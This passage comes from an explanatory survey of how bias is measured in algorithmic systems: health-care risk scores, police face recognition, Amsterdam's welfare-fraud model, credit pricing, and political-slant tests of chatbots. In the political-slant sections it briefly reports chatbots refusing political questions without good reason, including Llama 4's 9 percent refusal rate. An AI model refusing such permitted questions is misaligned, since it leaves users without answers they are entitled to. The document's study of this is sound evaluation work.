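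Sharing turns one manager's early luck into evidence for all ten, so they tend to settle on the same group. When one group really was better, sharing raised people's earnings by 17 percent. The even totals among isolated managers don't prove that each manager was even-handed, because ten managers with ten different favourites would produce the same totals. GPT-4o also stratified more than people did when it played the villages game alone, so sharing may align existing biases as well as create new ones. When all the managers favour the same group, applicants from the other groups have no employer left to give them a chance, which is similar to the systemic exclusion that Bone and colleagues measured.

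*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) comes closer to isolating a bias that arises from interactions between agents. In its experiment, 24 copies of a model played a game in random pairs. Each copy picked one of ten letters, and both gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each had a record of only its last five rounds, and the order of the letters changed every time. Eventually, all the copies picked the same letter.

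If the copies had no preferences, each letter should have won about equally often over many games. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference in their first choice, yet their populations settled on some letters much more often than others. The researchers suggest that the bias arises as copies accumulate different histories of matches and failures. For instance, a copy could give up one letter more quickly than another after a mismatch, which a test of its first choice would not reveal.

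The experiment found a harmless preference for a letter and did not involve decisions about people. But it shows that paired-input audits can miss biases of this kind, because they test one copy of a model with no history. To find such biases, auditors would have to let many copies interact over many rounds and compare the outcomes of repeated runs.

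## Measurements of systems in use

The hiring games and most of the audits used fictional applicants. Data from a system in use come from real people and include outcomes that prompts cannot reproduce, such as whether a patient fell ill or a borrower repaid a loan. They can also reveal failures that a system's users miss. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before any independent evaluation. An outside check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors could not notice these error rates because they see alerts one patient at a time.

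Field data also lack some of the information and control that an audit has. Real people differ in many ways, so a gap between groups can have several causes. Companies usually keep their models and training data secret. A decision also often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

### Spending in place of sickness

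Many US health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

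The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually, they could see the software's inputs, its scores and its label, as well as each patient's later illnesses and costs. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 percent, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45 percent.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, so in effect Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

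The software did not use race as an input. The problem was its label, the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The software predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate forecast of spending understated their need for care. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors.

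The scores were calibrated for spending but not for sickness, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The software would still have passed a fairness test that accepted spending as the label. It would also have passed a comparison of selection rates that ignored sickness, because Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the cutoff but only 11.9 percent of the whole sample, which looks like an advantage.

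To test whether the label was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same records, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of top patients | Their share of all spending | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
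| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way also accounted for less of the total spending, so an insurer interested only in the largest bills might still prefer to predict spending. The choice between the two depends on the programme's purpose, and predicting spending more accurately wouldn't settle it.

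In the study's best-known result, a simulation of removing the bias raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. It used patients' recorded illnesses, which a real model would have to predict, so the experiments with new labels are a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

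Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2 percent. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9 percent.

### What has changed since 2019

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with spending, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build on this work in a later version of the product.

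Developers may now be able to catch such a label earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method with which its developers compared the same three kinds of label, using records from only 1,024 patients. But a better label affects only whom a hospital invites. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) points out that enrolment also depends on trust, language and whether staff can reach the patient, so a hospital has to keep checking who takes part once the system is running.

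US regulation has both tightened and loosened. A 2024 federal rule prohibits health providers from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. Providers had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported that changing policy priorities and a reorganisation of the health department had made enforcement less certain. In 2026 the department issued a rule that eliminates disparate impact as a way to establish discrimination under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Software that doesn't use race is hard to challenge as disparate treatment, so disparate impact would have been the more natural way to challenge the spending label.

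### Face recognition from 2018 to now

*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates were as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from identifying someone, but the study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to investigate differences between groups in face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

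In December 2019, NIST published results for face recognition programs that compared two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. Some programs developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data contributed to the gap.

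Those programs are now old, but police still use software from the same period. In 2025 the UK's measurement institute tested software that the company Cognitec released in 2020 and that British police use to search the Police National Database. An officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, and the software gives each stored photograph a similarity score. It then lists the best matches that score above a chosen threshold.

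The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers, mainly actors and police cadets, among about 180,000 custody photographs. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the database also produces a list, and everyone on it is the wrong person. The testers therefore ran another 3,914 searches for people not in the database and counted how many returned at least one match.

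| Threshold | Finds a person who is in the database | False match, White | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

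At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black people produced false matches more than 100 times as often as searches for White people. That ratio is very uncertain, because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself. At 0.70 the ratio is only about 4, but the gap between the two rates is 39 percentage points, up from 5. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the software look fairer when measured by the ratio, but it also produces far more false matches. A claim about how much more often the software is wrong for one group means little without the threshold.

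Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then missed some groups more often than others. It found 97.9 percent of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3 percent of the White people and 86.9 percent of the Black people. False match rates also differed by sex. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men, so the average for Black people does not represent either group.

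A false match mostly harms the person in the stored photograph, who may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the race and sex of the people falsely matched if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. White men would be 69 percent of the people searched for but 29 percent of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70, while Black women would be 1 percent and 9 percent respectively.

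These estimates assume a database with equal numbers from each group, which the real one is unlikely to have. The real database is also much larger, with over 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. A larger database gives more chances for a false match at the same threshold. Most of the volunteers' photographs were of good quality, but crime scene images may not be. On the other hand, officers check the software's suggestions before acting on them, a step the test left out.

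### Police choices about thresholds

Field data look much better for a different use of face recognition, in which the Metropolitan Police scan crowds with live cameras and compare the faces with a watchlist. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct and that they led to 962 arrests. About 0.0003 percent of scans produced a false alert. But ten errors are too few for a reliable comparison between groups, and the alerts don't show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. The threshold of 0.6 used in these deployments also can't be compared with the thresholds in the laboratory's test, because each program has its own scale.

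A low threshold for database searches gives police forces more leads, so they have a reason to prefer it. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for more than a year before the government admitted it. Forces had successfully argued against a measure to address the bias, complaining that the measure produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had not been told about the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

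The Home Office has since bought new software that it says has "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Such a result can mean that the groups' error rates are equal or that the test was too small to detect a difference. The old software's false match rates at a threshold of 0.85 were 0.6 percent for Black people and 0.0 percent for White people, and this difference was not statistically significant either.

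### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Amsterdam spent years developing a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications staff should investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The model used 15 features, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background. Flagged applications were not automatically rejected, but an investigation could involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, which burdened applicants who were wrongly flagged.

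Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives group error rates for the original model, which the city calculated at the journalists' request:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

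Non-Dutch applicants did worse by every measure except the last. As with COMPAS, the city had to decide which measure counted. It chose the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Unlike the false positive rate, this measure can also be calculated without knowing whether applicants the model hadn't flagged deserved an investigation.

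The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers the model was meant to replace had different biases. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

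To correct the model, the city retrained it with more weight on past cases of Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight on the rest. On the earlier applications, this almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, groups the city had not tried to protect or equalise.

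In 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications for several months. This time Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The city, however, reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

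The disagreement is hard to settle because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving no group of applications from the same months for comparison. The city also couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results for the journalists. Part of the increase in flags probably came from a cutoff that was too low, since over half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients. This doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. Still, the pilot is good evidence that balancing error rates on old cases doesn't guarantee balanced rates on new ones.

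Amsterdam ended the project because it could not be certain of preventing discrimination. A council of residents and interest groups had advised the city to stop in March 2022. The council objected to features such as year of birth and to processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. Equal error rates would not have resolved the second objection.

### Outcomes for people who were turned away

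The labels for Amsterdam's model came only from past investigations, so nobody could tell how many problems the caseworkers had missed in applications they never investigated.

Lenders also can't observe whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from a group, and 54 of the 60 repay. If none of the 40 rejected applicants would have repaid, the lender wrongly rejected nobody. If all 40 would have repaid, it wrongly rejected 40 of 94 reliable applicants, or 43 percent. The lender's records are consistent with any rate from 0 to 43 percent, so nobody can tell from them whether it rejects reliable people from one group more often than from another.

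One remedy is for the lender to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. This leads to some extra defaults, much as exploring led to some bad hires in the hiring game. A welfare office could also investigate a random sample of applications, though this would burden people whom nobody had reason to suspect. The health study avoided the problem because hospitals record patients' illnesses whether or not the patients get a place in the programme.

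### Better credit scores and wider gaps

An accurate model with a suitable label can still widen the gap between groups. Suppose an old credit model gives every applicant a 10 percent risk of default, although half of them have a risk of 5 percent and half a risk of 15 percent. A better model predicts each applicant's risk correctly. If 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B are low-risk, the average predicted risk becomes 9 percent for group A and 11 percent for group B. The new predictions are more accurate for everyone, but group B now pays a higher average interest rate than group A, when both used to pay the same rate.

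*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares the default risk that a traditional statistical model and machine learning predicted for each borrower in US mortgage data. About 65 percent of White and Asian borrowers had a lower predicted risk under machine learning, compared with about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to VoxEU. The researchers attribute most of the change to the new models' flexibility in fitting complicated relationships, rather than to their ability to infer borrowers' race from other information.

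*Predictably Unequal?* also simulated a credit market in which lenders adopted the new models. An earlier draft of the paper predicted slightly more lending to every racial group, but larger differences in interest rates between groups and within them. Some minority borrowers would therefore get loans they would have been denied under the old model, while others would pay higher rates. These predictions come from a simple model of the market, so they don't show what happened when real lenders changed their software.

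*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 by a US online platform that already uses machine learning. The researchers compared profits, reasoning that loans to different groups should earn similar returns if a lender prices risk correctly. Default rates would be a poorer test. A lender could correctly reject everyone with a default risk above 10 percent and still see more defaults in one group, because more of that group's approved borrowers were close to the limit.

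Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent. Black borrowers and men therefore paid less than their risk justified, and women paid more than theirs justified. The lender's profit targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so it had not meant to accept lower returns from them.

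The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same features, without race or sex. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. The lender's model seems to have made the same errors, because at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The researchers inferred race and sex from names and other information, which may have made the differences look smaller than they were. They also had repayment data only for loans the lender had made, so they could test its prices but not its rejections.

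Adding estimates of race and sex to the model corrected the average errors for each group but hardly improved the model's overall ability to tell defaulters from other borrowers. It would also have widened some gaps. Approval rates would have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and risen by 1.5 points for women, and Black borrowers' average interest rate would have risen by 0.8 points. US lending law forbids this correction because it uses protected traits. But pricing differences that don't reflect creditworthiness could count as disparate impact, so a lender that leaves race and sex out of the model may still face a discrimination claim.

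## Ratings of political slant

A model's answers have a political slant if they tend to favour one side. Researchers can measure this only after choosing what an unslanted answer would look like, because no record can show whether, for example, a country ought to raise taxes on the wealthy. By contrast, they can check a lender's forecasts once it learns whether borrowers repaid.

Whether a chatbot's answer counts as politically slanted depends on the standard used. Suppose an American asks about the death penalty and the chatbot argues for abolition. If the standard is symmetry, the answer is acceptable only if the chatbot would argue equally well for keeping the penalty. If the standard is public opinion, the answer leans left, because Gallup polls have found majority support for the death penalty for decades. If the standard is the centre of the party system, the result depends on the country.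 Accuracy can be used to judge claims about whether executions deter murder, but not whether the state should execute murderers. Researchers can also ask readers whether the answer seems slanted, but readers may disagree with each other.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the principle that ChatGPT should be objective unless the user wants something else. It lists five ways an answer can fall short:

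- User invalidation is dismissing the user's view on political grounds, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation is repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression is presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage is giving only one side of a question that has several legitimate sides, when the user didn't ask for just one.
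- Political refusal is declining a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. They ranged from emotionally charged liberal questions, through neutral ones, to emotionally charged conservative ones. One of the company's own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above 0.

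These scores measure the amount of bias but not its direction, so two models with the same score could lean opposite ways. OpenAI found that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This could be a sign of a lean to the left, but part of the difference may come from the wording, because the questions in a set are not exact counterparts. In the set about the US border, the charged liberal question mentions racism and dying children, while the charged conservative one describes an invasion and proposes using the military.

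OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, which keeps this figure low. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones. Outsiders can't easily check the results, because OpenAI gave little detail about how it developed the questions and no way to reproduce the test, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*

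### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) applies the paired design of the hiring audits to politics. The two prompts in each pair request the same task on the same topic from opposite political sides. For example, one requests an argument for Democratic health policies and the other an argument for Republican ones. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria: even-handedness, meaning that both answers in a pair have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence; whether an answer acknowledges opposing views; and whether the model refuses the request.

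Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97 percent), followed by Grok 4 (96 percent), Claude Opus 4.1 (95 percent), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94 percent), GPT-5 (89 percent) and Meta's Llama 4 (66 percent). Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9 percent.

A model can get a high score by writing two equally one-sided essays. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46 percent of its answers, the highest share of any model. The score is also weak evidence of which side a model would take if a user asked an open question.

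Claude, Grok and Llama were tested with their system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, and Claude's included instructions to be politically balanced. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's score may not describe ChatGPT as people use it. Anthropic also had a political interest in doing well, since the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had publicly accused it of pushing liberal ideology, according to Fortune (2025). However, Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test.

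The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares grades from Claude and GPT-5 on a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one merely remarked that the issue was complex, or when both were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude gave such pairs failing grades. Llama's very low score therefore depends partly on how strict the grader's standard of even-handedness is.

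Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of individual pairs, while people doing a similar task agreed 85 percent of the time. This shows that the models are consistent graders, but they could still be wrong, because two models trained on similar text could share a slant and make the same mistakes.

### The latest scores

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) scores Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at 99 percent for even-handedness, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind this result. It ran its own test of 36 pairs on Sonnet and Haiku, using graders from other companies, and both models passed 34 to 36 of the pairs. With so few pairs, the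 margins of error run from 82 to 100 percent, so the test neither confirms nor contradicts the 99 percent score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers readers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no newer score. The company updated the page on October 20.

If several models really score 99 percent on Anthropic's test, it can no longer distinguish the best models from one another, though they may still differ on questions it leaves out. BBQ, the benchmark of stereotype questions, has the same problem.

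### Asking readers

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall judged slant by readers' perceptions. They wrote more than two dozen political questions of the kind people might ask a chatbot, and asked a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether models' answers seemed slanted. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reports that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. Brookings, by contrast, cites research in which users tended to prefer models that shared their beliefs.

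With this method, researchers don't have to decide which arguments belong to the left or the right, but the result depends on who the readers are. Suppose Democrats rate an answer 0 (neutral) and Republicans rate it −2 (clearly left). The average is −1 if the panel is evenly split, but only −0.4 if four fifths of it are Democrats. If the sample is representative, the average shows how people in one country perceive the answer at one time. It doesn't establish that the answer is actually slanted, because readers can also perceive a slant in an accurate statement they dislike.

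### Different verdicts in Washington and Sweden

In June 2026, Schaul tested six models for the *Washington Post* using Westwood and colleagues' questions. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words. Schaul recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check for consistency, he asked each model every question five times and used another model to classify the answers. Its classifications matched his in 98 percent of cases. He concluded that chatbots have clear political leanings, mostly to the left.

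Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology and other universities, reached a milder conclusion in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They had six models write texts in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and worded each request in neutral, positive and negative versions. This made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total. Most of the proposals came from online voter guides that also list the positions of all eight parties in parliament.

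Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text on a scale from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 25 neutral ones and 37 against. Its average was −0.46, compared with +0.83 for the other models. Measured by the average distance between positions, the Social Democrats were the closest party to every model, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The models often end up around the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

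The table compares the five companies whose models were in both tests. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the percentages from Schaul's test. In the Swedish columns, an issue counts as neutral if at least half of the model's texts on it were neutral or balanced.

| Company or model | US: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Sweden: neutral issues, out of 107 | Distance to Social Democrats | Distance to Moderates (centre-right) |
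|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 77 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Claude | 43% | 31 | 1.48 | 1.60 |
| Grok | 40% | 9 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Gemini | 7% | 43 | 1.49 | 1.58 |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the American test and the most neutral in the Swedish one. The two tests used different versions of the OpenAI, Claude and Gemini models, but both included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

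The prompts' 30-word limit explains some of the contrast. Anthropic's spokesperson told Schaul that Claude usually has more space to give context. A model that would cover both sides in a full essay may have to drop one in 30 words. But the limit doesn't explain all of it, since Gemini fitted both sides into 93 percent of its answers. Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce Schaul's one-sided results.

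Ratings of slant also depend on the country. Schaul counted support for single-payer health care as left-leaning, which it is in American politics. Sweden has higher taxes and more extensive public services than the United States, so a text that is on the left in American politics may be near the centre there. Bruinsma and colleagues add that an American study with a similar design found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

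The Swedish measure also makes models look moderate. It scores each party's position on an issue as +1, +2, −1 or −2. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on every issue, so it would be 1 point from a party with a mild view and 2 points from a party with a strong one. If a party felt strongly about half the issues, its average distance from that model would be 1.5. All the distances in the table are close to 1.5. For OpenAI's mostly neutral model in particular, they may depend more on how strongly each party feels than on the model's politics.

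Averages over many issues can also hide a slant on a few of them. Grok was much more supportive than the other models of making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22 against −0.03), and of deporting people immediately for minor offences (+1.43 against +0.63). A voter who asked Grok only about migration would get texts well to the right of the other models' texts, although Grok's overall distances to the Social Democrats and the Moderates are nearly equal.

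The Swedish result calls for caution for other reasons too. One of the "neutral" prompts requests an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites support. This may partly explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any neutrally worded issue. The work is a preliminary draft, and people have not finished checking the automatic classifications. Not all Scandinavian researchers agree with its verdict. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes an early 2026 Danish study of ChatGPT, Gemini and other models, which concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

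Multiple-choice quizzes give different results again. Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes designed for people. Grok had moved to the right on one since an earlier study, but the other classified it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, a chatbot that the social media company Gab built to be conservative, got the most right-wing result available on one quiz. Yet in Schaul's test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Picking a conservative option from a list and writing a conservative argument seem to be different abilities.

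### Answers that depend on the user

In all of these tests, the model had no information about the person asking the questions, but commercial chatbots often have a good deal. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, even if the user never asked it to remember them.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton audit of ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the 2026 midterms. Participants first reported their politics. A browser extension then sent the same election questions through each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

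ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting doesn't change, so the researchers measured how far apart the ratings were with memory on and off, then subtracted the gap between ratings given under the same setting. Memory added 0.12 standard deviations to the difference between ratings, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. It also moved answers towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.08 points. Differences between participants can't explain the shift, because the researchers compared each user's answers with memory to the same user's answers without it.

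An average this small could come from a slight change in every answer or a large change in a few. One answer in 36 moving by three points would be enough. Some changes were that large. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. But only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. Most of the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise.

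Personalisation that shifts an answer towards the user's party can make it more balanced. When a Republican in Ohio asked about the Senate race, the judges rated the answer −1.5 with memory off and 0, or no slant, with memory on.

The results are preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change as they refine their methods. The sample is small, and both judges are language models, one of them made by the company that makes ChatGPT. The evidence that memory changes the slant is stronger than the evidence that it favours the user's own party. However, Fortune (2025) reports that in an earlier, large MIT study, models' answers also tended to shift when users said things like "I am a Democrat". Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that Adam Berinsky and colleagues, who are studying voters' use of AI in a separate project, have stressed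 that it is too early for firm conclusions about systemic bias.

Whether personalised slant is a fault again depends on the standard used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that personalisation was the solution, because "neutral" means different things to different people. This defence is reasonable when users choose a slant, but weaker when the slant comes from past conversations on other subjects, since users may not realise that someone else would get a different answer.

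*Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week before the election, people asked the chatbot how to vote in only about 0.01 percent of US conversations, although 5.75 percent touched on politics or social issues. The political share rose to about 10 percent on Election Day. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judges and ballot measures than on prominent races. Tests built around national controversies largely miss these local contests, where voters may have little other information to compare with the answer.

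### When the facts favour one side

Tests that use paired prompts treat symmetrical answers as the ideal, even when the evidence favors one side. The Decoder objects that on some of Schaul's topics, right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so demanding balance would mean treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion. On other topics, the evidence may count against left-leaning positions. Anthropic's test has this weakness because its grader checks whether both answers offer similarly strong evidence. If ten good studies support one side and two support the other, a model may fail for reporting them all accurately but pass if it leaves out eight of the ten.

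One reply is that facts alone can't answer most political questions. Hall told Schaul that, unlike a question about the speed of light, these questions require people to add their values to the facts. Both companies also require balance only on some questions. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Under this approach, a chatbot can state plainly that human emissions are warming the planet and still give both sides of the argument about a petrol tax.

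The reply works well for many of Schaul's questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college or raise taxes on the wealthy. Facts are relevant to these questions but don't settle them. It works less well where people disagree about what is settled. When Schaul asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Gemini's answer was the best by the standard of symmetry, but a critic could say that it treated an indefensible act as an open question. Somebody has to decide which questions should be answered with arguments on both sides, and that decision can itself be slanted.

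Some scholars argue that neutrality is impossible, because a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. Brookings accepts that perfect neutrality is out of reach but argues that companies can approximate it, for example by presenting all reasonable views or labelling biased answers. Some answers are still less slanted than others. An answer that gives the best arguments for and against the death penalty is closer to neutral than one that gives only the case for abolition, even if neither is free of political assumptions.

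A test that measures only left-right slant can also miss other political tendencies. A study by Meta's Oversight Board found leading chatbots far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). It is sensible to expect chatbots to be equally willing to criticise any leader, but not to criticise all leaders equally, because some have done worse things than others.

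### Neutrality in US government purchases

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Fortune, it bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas, and describes diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. Models they buy must be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings criticises the order for defining ideological bias broadly, to include concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The order does not restrict the chatbots that companies offer the public.

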